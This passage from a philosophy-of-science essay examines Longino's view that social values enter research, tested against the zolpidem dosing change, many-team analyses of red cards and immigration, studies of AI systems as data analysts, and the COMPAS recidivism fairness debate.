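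On the second reading, standards take on values from the setting in which people use them. How well simplicity works depends on what the world is like, and people's values have shaped the social world. In a society that treats men as the normal case, a scientist who wants one standard type will probably pick men, and the resulting theory will reinforce the habit of treating men as normal. Johnson finds this reading more compelling but acknowledges that it may go beyond what Longino meant.

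This argument seems to conflate two of the relations that Ward distinguished. If a government dams a river for political reasons, a hydrologist downstream needs a different formula to predict the flow. Political values helped cause the facts that make the new formula right, but they are not the hydrologist's reason for trusting it. Similarly, sexism may explain why a simple theory is inaccurate in one society and harmless in another without being part of what "simple" means. Longino herself concludes more cautiously that the traditional virtues have no fixed political meaning, and suggests that simplicity might have different effects in a society that valued diversity and equality.

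### One dose of a sleeping drug

Johnson's main example of the second reading is zolpidem, a sleeping drug sold as Ambien. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Johnson argues that researchers wanted a simple account and took the male body as standard, and that many women were therefore still impaired when they drove the next morning.

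In January 2013 the FDA told manufacturers of the sleeping drug zolpidem to halve the recommended dose for women, from 10 to 5 milligrams for the ordinary tablets. Women clear the drug from their blood more slowly than men. In trials, eight hours after a 10-milligram dose, about 15 per cent of women and 3 per cent of men still had more than 50 nanograms per millilitre in their blood, a level the agency thought could make driving dangerous.

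Those figures show that the two groups differ, but not why anyone had recommended a single dose. Johnson's only citation for the episode is a news report on the change. Researchers may have treated men as the norm, or they may have known about the difference and judged it too small to matter. Only the first explanation would support Johnson's account of how simplicity took on a social value.

Pharmacologists have also disputed whether women needed a lower dose. David Greenblatt, Jerold Harmatz and Thomas Roth reviewed the research in *Zolpidem and Gender* (2019). They accepted that women have higher levels of zolpidem in their blood, but found that driving studies did not show impairment in either sex eight hours after an ordinary 10-milligram tablet. They concluded that the evidence did not support halving the dose for women, and warned that too low a dose might leave their insomnia untreated.

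If they are right, the simple recommendation was adequate for next-day driving, although it ignored a real difference between bodies; if the FDA is right, it put women at risk. Deciding who is right requires evidence about driving, and neither simplicity nor heterogeneity can replace it. The two-dose rule is also fairly simple. Most women in the trials were below the agency's threshold and a few men were above it, so someone who cared most about individual differences might prefer to measure how fast each patient clears the drug.

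A social value plausibly enters the decision when the evidence is incomplete, because an agency has to weigh car crashes against sleepless nights. But that is a judgement about the harm of being wrong, and the agency would have to make it even if simplicity were neutral.

### Steel's reply

Daniel Steel offered a way to keep the distinction between kinds of value while accepting much of what Longino says about simplicity. In *Epistemic Values and the Argument from Inductive Risk* (2010), he proposed that a value is epistemic if it helps researchers reach the truth. Some values do so almost everywhere. Internal consistency, for example, is always relevant because a theory that contradicts itself cannot be true. Other values are epistemic only in suitable circumstances. Agreement with accepted theories helps if those theories are roughly right, and simplicity can help when data are noisy, because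 a complicated model may fit random variation that will not recur.

On this account, Longino's examples show that some values on Kuhn's list depend on their setting, but not that they are political, just as a compass is still an instrument for finding north even though it fails beside a large magnet. Steel's test also explains what is wrong when a scientist prefers a simple model of the family because it makes the father's authority look natural. The scientist may prefer simplicity, but for a reason that has nothing to do with truth.

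But Steel's test doesn't favour Kuhn's list over Longino's. If husbands and wives often want different things, looking for differences within the household helps economists to reach the truth, so heterogeneity is an epistemic value in that setting. A defender of the value-free ideal who adopts the test can therefore no longer treat the traditional virtues as privileged and the feminist ones as merely political, and must judge each virtue by whether it helps researchers to reach the truth in a given field.

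Longino can add that to judge whether simplicity promotes truth about families, economists need evidence about families, which they will interpret using background assumptions. If everyone in the field shares an assumption about who runs a household, they may sincerely count simplicity as a guide to truth when it is not. Steel explains what would make them wrong but not how they would find out. Longino answers that a community should treat its standards as provisional and revise them in response to other communities as well as to the world it studies.

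## Many research teams with one dataset and Longino's rules for criticism

Longino thinks that objectivity belongs to communities, because a careful and honest scientist can still fail to notice a belief that she has never heard anyone question. Longino's remedy is criticism, under rules that the community has to follow. Since the 2010s, researchers have run experiments in which many teams analyse the same data. They were not designed to test Longino's account, but they show how much competent analysts disagree, whether criticism brings them closer, and whether their values explain the differences.

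### The four conditions

Longino calls criticism transformative when a community has to answer it and can change its beliefs as a result. In the 1996 essay, she names four conditions that make such criticism possible.

1. *Public venues.* People need recognised places, such as journals and conferences, to criticise evidence, methods and assumptions. An objection that someone raises only in private corrects nobody else.
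2. *Uptake.* Tolerating dissent is not enough. The community's beliefs must change over time in response to it, or a journal could print every objection while the field ignored them all.
3. *Shared public standards.* Critics need something to appeal to, such as agreement with the data. The standards oblige members to answer criticism that bears on their aims and excuse them from answering the rest. People can criticise the standards too, while holding other standards fixed.
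4. *Equality of intellectual authority.* Agreement must come from argument, and not from political or economic power or from shutting dissenters out. This does not give everyone an equal say on every matter regardless of training or record, and Longino later renamed the condition "tempered equality".

Criticism under these conditions should remove scientists' personal preferences. It should also stop an assumption from dominating just because it is common or unnoticed. It cannot remove background assumptions altogether, because data count as evidence only in combination with them.

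Criticism within a community cannot easily expose an assumption that every member shares. In her later essay, Longino warns that good criticism may even strengthen such an assumption, because it then appears to have survived scrutiny that it never received. She therefore wants communities to listen to outsiders. She calls a belief justified in the narrow sense if it has survived criticism from every perspective within the community, and in the broad sense if it has also survived criticism from every perspective outside it. The critics who could expose an assumption may live far away or not be born yet, so a community can never be sure that a belief is justified in the broad sense.

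### One question about red cards

In the best-known many-team experiment, described in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave the same data to 29 teams with 61 analysts. They asked the teams whether football referees are more likely to send off players with dark skin. The data covered 2,053 men who played in the top English, French, German or Spanish division in 2012–13, and every referee they had played under in their careers. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

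The organisers compared the teams' answers as odds ratios. If *p*₁ is the chance that a player with very dark skin gets a red card, and *p*₂ the chance for a player with very light skin, then

odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)].

A ratio of 1 means no difference. If referees sent off the lightest-skinned players in 10 of every 1,000 games, for example, a ratio of 1.31 would mean they sent off the darkest-skinned players in about 13.

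The teams' estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency for darker-skinned players to be sent off more often, nine found no significant relationship, and none found a significant tendency the other way. Most teams agreed more closely than the full range suggests. Of the 29 estimates, 22 fell between 1.10 and 1.48, and the highest was very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. Still, a reader who saw only one team's work would have had nearly a one in three chance of reading that there was no significant effect.

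Each team had to choose which variables to adjust for, such as a player's position, height, club or league, and how to allow for referees who give many red cards. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of such variables. Neither the teams' statistical expertise nor the quality of their analyses, as judged by other analysts, explained the spread in their results.

The experiment also met Longino's conditions better than most research does. After a first round of analysis, each team read the other teams' methods, with the results removed, and received comments from an average of about five teams before having a chance to revise. Later, when the results were public, one team leader noticed that adjusting for club and league might explain why some teams had found nothing. The records gave each player's club and league at a single date, but the red cards came from whole careers. The organisers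 asked the ten teams concerned to repeat their analyses without those variables, but let them choose which version to submit, and some kept the variables. Daniel Molden, a co-author, objected that including them was a major mistake and not a defensible choice.

Discussion affected the analysts' beliefs more clearly than their methods. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average confidence that referees gave more red cards to darker-skinned players rose slightly after the group discussion, from 0.61 to 0.75, and the spread of opinion shrank by about two fifths. Most came to agree that there was a relationship but that its cause was unknown. The estimates stayed far apart, though without a comparison group that received no feedback, we can't tell how much further apart they would otherwise have been. By Longino's rules, the project arguably provided a good venue for criticism but achieved only partial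 uptake, since a few rounds of criticism exposed a doubtful assumption that some analysts still kept.

None of this shows that social values influenced the analyses. Silberzahn and colleagues asked the analysts what they expected to find, which is a factual belief, and even that did not predict their results. The correlation between initial beliefs and final estimates was only 0.14, and its confidence interval included zero. Beliefs after the analysis had a correlation of 0.43 with the estimates, so the analysts seem to have adjusted their beliefs to their results. Training may explain many of the choices, since analysts often use a method because they know it.

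### Immigration and support for welfare

In a second experiment, research teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies, a question on which researchers are more likely to have political commitments. For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams. The teams received survey data from 31 countries, which included six questions about whether government should provide things such as pensions, health care and jobs. They also received figures on immigrants' share of each population and on yearly changes in it. The organisers promised authorship to every researcher who finished, whatever the result, to remove the usual reward for a striking finding.

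Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models, no two identical. A little over half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 17 per cent were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable with these data in 12.

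Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the variation. They catalogued 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, and used a survey of the researchers' expertise, attitudes to immigration and belief in the hypothesis. The decisions, the survey answers and the conditions the organisers had assigned left 95.2 per cent of the variation in the numerical results unexplained. The researchers' own characteristics accounted for at most 1.2 per cent. Half of the teams, chosen at random, had discussed the task online before starting, but this also explained very little. Comparing these teams with the rest tests the effect of criticism more closely than the football study did, though one online discussion before the analysis is much less than Longino has in mind.

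In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), the sociologist Per Engzell objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits but not for health care, so two teams could report different numbers and both be right. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had wanted to reproduce the usual situation in social science, where researchers have a loosely worded hypothesis and some data that seem suitable. Both points seem correct. Some of the variation comes from an ambiguous question, much as Altmann found five meanings in the question of whether male animals are more aggressive. Researchers still have to choose which meaning to test, and readers of a single article may never learn that they made a choice.

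Research teams do not always disagree this much. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which at least 80 per cent of 38 teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about a group of people. Agreement tended to be lower where the earlier literature was weak or inconsistent. Researchers therefore have to find out field by field how much room the data leave for disagreement.

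### Did the teams' politics predict their results?

The researchers in the immigration experiment said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed before they saw any data. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) sorted the 71 teams by these answers and compared their estimates, which are in standard deviations. A positive estimate means that immigration goes with more support for social policies.

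| Teams' view of immigration | Teams | Average estimate | Average score from anonymous reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 31 | 0.014 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0.35 |
| Unfavourable | 9 | −0.019 | 0.03 |

The two groups' average estimates differ little, but the extremes differ more. Of the estimates from teams with an unfavourable view, 11.9 per cent were significantly negative, compared with 2.8 per cent from teams with a favourable view. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, Borjas and Breznau found a statistically significant gap of 0.085 between the two groups. This is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but it is large compared with the range in which most estimates fell.

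They also found a plausible route from politics to results. Five decisions, in combination, accounted for about two thirds of the gap:

- whether to merge the survey questions into one measure
- whether to count all immigrants or only recent arrivals
- whether to model variation between countries and years separately
- whether to include every country
- whether to include the survey from 2016.

Only teams with an unfavourable view used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only teams with a favourable view used those that gave the most positive.

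The 2022 article had found no such link in the same data. Borjas and Breznau explain that its main analysis held the teams' design choices constant. If politics affects results through those choices, that method hides the effect, just as a study of smoking would miss most of the harm if it compared only people with equally healthy lungs.

This looks like the evidence Longino's argument needs. The data left choices open, and a contextual value apparently helped settle them. The result also held when the analysis controlled for whether the researchers had believed the hypothesis beforehand, which suggests that the value had an effect separate from what they expected to find. In Ward's terms, the value would be acting as a cause. Nobody recorded why the teams discarded some models and kept others, so the data cannot show that politics was anyone's motive.

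The finding is fragile, however. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but reported that an error in coding one variable had excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results went against the hypothesis. With those points restored, the effect was no longer significant. Auspurg and Brüderl add that the effect disappears under the outcome measure and weighting used in the 2022 article. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau rejected the criticism and pointed out that they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample and of data collected for another purpose.

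Borjas and Breznau tried 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect in 88 per cent of them, by a fairly lenient test. But every version uses the same data, so running many of them does little to guard against error if the data leave out four teams. The adjusted gap is also more than twice the raw one, mainly because they adjusted for discipline, which was itself a choice. With only nine teams on one side, the link between politics and results is best treated as a possibility to test with new teams. The evidence that results varied widely is much stronger than the evidence that values contributed to the variation.

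People can also favour a result without a political stake in it. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, gave applicants for research jobs a programming task and randomly varied whether a simple coding mistake would produce an expected or an unexpected answer. Applicants were 20 per cent more likely to catch the mistake when the answer was unexpected. If everyone in a field expects the same answer, errors that produce it will tend to go unnoticed. The expectation may come from a social value, as it perhaps did in the early research on baboons, or simply from a recent textbook.

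### Ruphy's objections

The philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy thinks Longino's case has serious empirical weaknesses. Longino claims that even properly conducted research cannot screen out contextual values. An example supports that claim only if the research was properly conducted and values still influenced the result. Much of the evidence in earlier disputes fails this test, because researchers later exposed the doubtful assumptions behind it by ordinary scientific means.

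The many-team experiments answer half of this objection. The analysts were competent, worked in public view and had little to gain from a particular result, and they still disagreed. But the experiments are only weak evidence that values caused the disagreement. Longino can reply that she needs no statistics, because she claims only that no method *guarantees* the absence of values, and that follows from the need for background assumptions. The reply works, but it makes her claim less important, because research may still be free of values without such a guarantee.

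Ruphy's second objection is that the remedy is too demanding to work. Longino wants a dialogue in which all relevant perspectives are represented, and the immigration experiment did not achieve that even with 161 researchers. According to City Journal, half of them wanted looser immigration laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones. An ordinary article has a few authors and two or three reviewers, who seldom see the data.

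Longino could treat her conditions as an ideal to approach, as defenders of the value-free ideal treat theirs. Neither side can then dismiss the other's ideal merely because nobody fully attains it. It is more useful to compare partial measures, some of which take little effort. Silberzahn and colleagues advise an analyst who works alone to run every defensible analysis she can think of and report them all. This advice is limited by what one person can think of. Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 models in this way, and a list of 23 decisions explained about 16 per cent of the variation among them, several times the share it explained among the real teams' models. The real teams had differed in ways that the simulation did not include. This is a practical reason to involve other people, whether or not the differences have anything to do with values.

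Ruphy's alternative draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described science as a competition in which scientists seek recognition from their rivals. Rivals have reason to look for each other's mistakes, so competition may protect research even if scientists have no duty to include more perspectives. It should work well against errors that a rival can see, but it offers less protection against assumptions that all the rivals share.

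### Kitcher on the rational and the social

*The Fate of Knowledge* opens with what Longino calls the rational–social dichotomy, the belief that either good reasons or social causes, but not both, explain why scientists accept a theory. She accuses sociologists of using the social causes to dismiss the reasons, and philosophers of treating social influences as a source of bias. She argues instead that criticism is both social and rational. When a colleague points out a flaw and the author repairs it, a social exchange has improved the justification.

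Philip Kitcher, one of the philosophers Longino accused of holding this view, replies in *The Third Way* (2002) that hardly any of them hold it. He, Alvin Goldman and Susan Haack all accept that scientists form beliefs by interacting with one another, and that some ways of organising those interactions are better at leading to truth than others. He says that philosophers can ask whether social forces distort science without assuming that they do.

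Kitcher seems to have the stronger case on the history of the debate, but he does not think the point damages Longino's positive account, which he prefers to his own earlier one. In *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, Wray explains that her account is distinctive because it treats the processes that turn opinion into knowledge as social in the sense that several people are needed to sustain them. This is a stronger claim than that scientists influence one another.

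A more useful criticism is that Longino does not distinguish between two reasons for including more people. Kitcher calls one the Millian problem, after John Stuart Mill. A community may overlook a true hypothesis because the people likely to think of it are absent, and his example is primatology before women entered it in large numbers. Solving this problem requires more varied researchers. The other is the interest problem, in which a community may reach true conclusions that serve only some people's needs, as when medical research neglects the infectious diseases of poor countries. Solving that requires changing who allocates the money.

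The distinction also shows how much of Longino's fourth condition a defender of the value-free ideal could accept. The interest problem concerns the choice of topics, where defenders of the ideal have always allowed values. The Millian problem concerns missing hypotheses, which someone can want included purely for accuracy. Such a defender would disagree with Longino's claim that a community may legitimately keep relying on assumptions with social content, provided they have survived criticism.

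### Cranks and hostile critics

If everyone deserves a hearing, a community may have to spend its time answering people who are ignorant or who want to obstruct it. Kitcher notes that Longino sees the danger of letting the uninformed vote, but complains that she says little about how to avoid it. A company that sells a harmful product can also pay for objections, and each reply helps make the matter look unsettled.

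Longino's third condition is part of the answer. It requires critics to appeal to standards the community shares, so the community has no duty to respond to an objection that has no bearing on its aims. The second condition, which requires responding to criticism, should also apply to critics. Someone who repeats an objection after getting a good answer fails it, and the community can reasonably stop replying. This deals with paid obstruction fairly well, because the community can judge how people behave in the argument without having to prove their motives.

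Longino's account deals less well with critics who reject the standards themselves. Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, recalls that supporters of hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment resented the preference for randomised trials and wanted doctors' anecdotes to count. Sample also mentions the AIDS activists of the 1980s, who fought the medical establishment for credibility. Both groups were outsiders who challenged how researchers tested drugs, so a rule that admits only critics who accept current standards would have excluded the activists too.

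Longino does allow people to criticise standards by appealing to other standards or goals. Many AIDS activists did this. They learned how trials work and argued, for example, that strict entry rules produced results that did not apply to typical patients. A researcher who wants reliable results has reason to take that objection seriously. Someone who wants anecdotes to replace trials has to explain how anecdotes would separate the drug's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway. Telling these two kinds of criticism apart takes judgement, and the people who judge are usually the ones being criticised.

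Sample concludes that Longino's rules rest on a form of political liberalism, since any rule about who may speak with authority also orders society. That seems right. The rules may still be good, but Longino cannot defend them solely by saying that they produce knowledge, because the people they exclude may ask who gave her the right to set them.

### AI systems as analysts

AI systems can now carry out a whole statistical analysis, so people may want to use many programs in place of many researchers. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned against relying on AI in this way in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They described the risk of two kinds of monoculture but did not measure it. In a monoculture of knowing, questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the others. In a monoculture of knowers, scientists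 treat AI as if it had no standpoint or combined every standpoint, and so see less need for colleagues who differ from them. This second kind is close to what Haraway called the god trick.

Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure narrowing in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, among about 41 million from the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics nearly 5 per cent smaller, and scientists engaged less with one another's work. The likely reason is that AI is most useful where data are plentiful. This loss of variety serves no obvious social value. Scientists were not assigned AI at random, however, so some of the difference may reflect which fields took it up.

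Martin Bertran, Riccardo Fogliato and Zhiwei Steven Wu (2026) repeated the many-team design with AI systems in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They had the systems test fixed hypotheses on three datasets, and varied the underlying language model and the outlook they instructed it to adopt. The estimates differed widely, and the systems often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Changing the model or the outlook shifted the results, even after the researchers removed analyses with faulty methods.

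Because the analysis is so easy to repeat, a researcher can see which choices change the answer. But repetition is a poor substitute for outside critics. Copies of one model have learned from the same text and probably share many assumptions, and Longino thinks shared assumptions are the ones a community is least able to catch by itself. The design does let an experimenter assign an outlook to a program and see what changes, which was impossible with the human researchers in the immigration study. The result shows that an outlook can alter an analysis while the methods remain acceptable. Borjas, Breznau and their critics still dispute whether human researchers' convictions affect their work in the same way.

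## Scores that predict reoffending

Courts in the United States use software to predict whether individual defendants will reoffend. A wrong prediction can keep someone in jail who would not have broken the law again, whereas other researchers can later correct a study's wrong conclusion about football referees. The best-known program is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which philosophers have used to test whether the arguments against value-free science also apply to algorithms.

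The company Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS. Defendants answer a questionnaire, often when they are booked into jail, and the program produces several scores from 1 to 10. The score for general reoffending is supposed to predict whether a person will commit a new offence within two years. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Judges can consult the scores when they set bail, order detention before trial, pass sentence or consider parole. A 2018 article in *Science Advances* described the program as using 137 inputs. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* answered that most of these concern defendants' needs and play no part in the risk score.

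### Two standards of fairness

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, made COMPAS famous. It reported that the software was biased against Black people. ProPublica published the method and figures in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial, and matched them with later arrests. They had two years of records for 7,214 people. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending because, according to Northpointe's own guide, supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

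| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

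Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were therefore nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same risk in both groups, as the last row suggests. ProPublica's reporters answered the company by accepting that the scores might look fair to judges, the main customers, but said that they looked very different to defendants.

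Each side answered a reasonable question. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often people with that score reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely he is to get a high score anyway. Haraway's advice to ask whose position a description comes from is useful here because both descriptions are accurate.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake also affected the predictive values, but it made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica had based its accusation of bias.

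### Why a score can seldom meet both

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides could not both have had what they wanted. Her proof uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, also called the base rate.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
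- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly labels *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly labelled high risk. Dividing that by the number who do not reoffend, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives

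FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but *p* differs, FPR must differ too. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups. In a group of 1,000 people of whom half reoffend, the tool labels 300 of the 500 reoffenders high risk. Those 300 are 60 per cent of everyone labelled high risk, so the tool also wrongly labels 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, an FPR of 40 per cent. In a second group of 1,000, only 30 per cent reoffend. The tool labels 180 of those 300 high risk, along with 120 of the other 700 people, so the FPR is about 17 per cent.

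A developer could lower the first group's rate to 17 per cent as well and keep the predictive value at 60 per cent. But the formula shows that the tool would then have to miss 74 per cent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40 per cent of the other group's.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability of reoffending instead of a high-risk or low-risk label. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that about 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent risk should reoffend in each group. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The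 result also applies to human judges, because it doesn't depend on how anyone makes the estimates. Skeem and Lowenkamp, in *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, make the same point in a study of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision.

No further facts about defendants would show whether equal predictive values matter more than equal false positive rates, whereas archaeologists could hope to find out what the stone tools were for. Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Facts still matter to the dispute, because ProPublica and Northpointe both counted arrests, not crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the difference in *p* comes from policing, and better data would reduce that difference.

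### Johnson's extension to algorithms

Johnson uses COMPAS as the main example in an argument about machine learning in general. She sets aside the familiar complaints that data record past injustice and that engineers have commercial motives, and argues in four steps that even a superhuman engineer without such motives could not make a value-free algorithm.

1. *Machine learning programs draw conclusions that go beyond their data.* They use known cases to make predictions about new ones, as scientists do.
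2. *The data are always compatible with many different predictions.* A program therefore needs assumptions that the data do not supply, and there is no general procedure for choosing them. In Johnson's slogan, "there can be no algorithm for building algorithms".
3. *Epistemic values alone cannot justify the choice of assumptions.* This is Longino's argument about simplicity and the other traditional virtues, in the two versions that Johnson finds in it.
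4. *Any conclusion that goes beyond the data may be wrong.* Somebody has to judge how much risk of error is acceptable, and that depends on the harm an error would do.

The first two steps are hard to deny. The third has the same weaknesses here as in economics, and Sterkenburg doubts it shows that the learning step itself is value-laden. The fourth, which philosophers call the argument from inductive risk, matters most for COMPAS.

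### Inductive risk

Richard Rudner gave the argument its classic form in 1953. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis beyond doubt, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends, in Rudner's words, on "how serious a mistake would be". In Johnson's version of Rudner's example, a manufacturer should demand more certainty that its seat-belt buckles are sound than that its trouser-belt buckles are. Heather Douglas revived the argument around 2000. She added that scientists' statements carry authority and people act on them, so scientists have the ordinary duty not to be reckless or negligent about the consequences.

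The argument applies easily to software. Johnson imagines a program that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75 per cent would be inconvenient if the program switched on the lights in an office, but lethal if it were used in a self-driving car.

For a risk score, the argument can be put in numbers. Suppose that a defendant has a probability *r* of reoffending, and that failing to flag someone who reoffends is *k* times as bad as flagging someone who does not. Flagging the defendant then does less expected harm than not flagging him when *r* × *k* is greater than 1 − *r*, which is the same as

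*r* > 1/(1 + *k*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Chouldechova cites estimates of *k* from 2.6 to more than 15, which would lower the threshold to between 28 per cent and about 6 per cent. Someone who thinks it ten times worse to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one would set it at 91 per cent. People with these different thresholds could agree that a defendant's risk is 40 per cent and still disagree about whether to call him high risk.

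Longino's argument is about an earlier step, the choice of background assumptions, which social values may affect without anyone noticing. Rudner's argument would apply even if everyone agreed about what the evidence showed and how strongly. Rudner also has in mind a value that a scientist should weigh deliberately. In Ward's terms, it is a justification for accepting the hypothesis, whereas the values in Longino's account of human evolution were at most causes. Sober's conclusion that values supply no information about probabilities is not an objection to Rudner, because *k* changes the threshold in the inequality above but does not change *r*.

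Johnson interprets the COMPAS dispute as an argument about inductive risk. People who want equal false positive rates think that wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous does serious harm. She cites the philosopher Clinton Castro, who points out that the American justice system already harms Black people more, so the same mistake may do more damage to them. Supporters of risk scores also appeal to harm, arguing that judges without scores would make more biased decisions.

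The harm an error does also depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives everyone labelled high risk the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. If those sentences differ by 12 months, ProPublica's error rates imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not. Federal probation officers, however, use a different score partly to decide who gets help. Someone wrongly labelled low risk there goes without that help, while the opposite error may mean giving support to someone who does not need it. So a developer who doesn't know how people will use a score can't know which mistakes to avoid.

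### Can a program just report probabilities?

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. On this view a program could report that a defendant has a 40 per cent risk of reoffending, and the judge would supply the values. This matches how Northpointe says people should use COMPAS. Johnson notes that Northpointe's guide for practitioners divides the work into assessing, interpreting, planning, carrying out the plan and evaluating the results, and that the software is a tool for the first step only.

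Rudner had expected this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 40 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 40 per cent, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey's supporters respond that being 40 per cent confident is a state of mind, not an act of acceptance. Critics doubt that real scientists have such exact degrees of confidence, and say that in practice scientists have to choose a figure. Johnson concedes that a computer may come closer than a scientist to the ideal reasoner that Jeffrey's reply requires, which would make the reply stronger for algorithms.

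Gregor Betz later defended the value-free ideal without relying on exact probabilities. He proposed that scientists hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them, for example by giving a range or stating the assumptions behind a result. A court report might state that, in one county, between 30 and 50 per cent of people with a certain score were arrested again within two years. If the records are sound, nobody has to weigh the harm of error before accepting this claim. But a range wide enough to be safe may not help a judge.

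Johnson gives three answers to the proposal that programs should only report probabilities. First, people treat the scores as authoritative. She cites evidence that the scores sway judges' decisions, often in ways that widen sentencing gaps between groups. Second, most machine learning programs also classify people or images and trigger actions, so a value-free ideal limited to probabilities would cover few of the programs in use. Third, the proposal does not address Longino's argument about how to choose standards.

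The evidence about judges gives developers a reason to present scores carefully, but it does not show that the probability itself depends on a value judgement. If judges overreact to a risk of 40 per cent, the developer should explain the figure better; printing 30 per cent instead would be dishonest. Johnson is right about programs that classify, but the point partly supports Jeffrey, because it implies that a program that only reported probabilities might escape the argument from inductive risk.

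COMPAS gives defendants a rank from 1 to 10, which is not a probability, and a label of low, medium or high, which already contains a judgement about how much risk matters. The same label can also cover different risks. ProPublica found that 61 per cent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 48 per cent of women with the same label did. Northpointe's defence compared Black and white defendants, so it did not address this difference. To rely on Jeffrey's reply, the company would have to replace the labels with percentages that are accurate for both sexes.

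Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict between measures of fairness also affects probabilities, so reporting probabilities would not avoid it. But it would give a defender of the value-free ideal a reason to prefer calibration without appealing to a social value. Calibration is a form of accuracy, and people can want a score to be accurate whatever their politics. The demand that non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups has no such epistemic justification. The defender would still need a social value to claim that a calibrated score is fair to use.

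### The choices behind a number

Calibration does not determine what any one person's score should be. A model that uses only a defendant's age and one that uses age and previous arrests can both be calibrated, yet the first might give a 20-year-old with no record a 50 per cent risk and the second 30 per cent. The second uses more information, but it still leaves out many facts about him. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a study of a tool in use for more than 15 years, starts from the observation that models of similar accuracy can make different predictions about the same person. This is underdetermination of the kind Longino described, and it arises before anyone sets a threshold.

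In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) argues that developers cannot avoid making trade-offs, and that these reflect values. Such trade-offs arise throughout a system's development, and the history of COMPAS has examples from each stage.

- *Framing the problem.* Somebody decided to predict who would reoffend, when they could have tried to predict who would stay out of trouble if they had help finding work.
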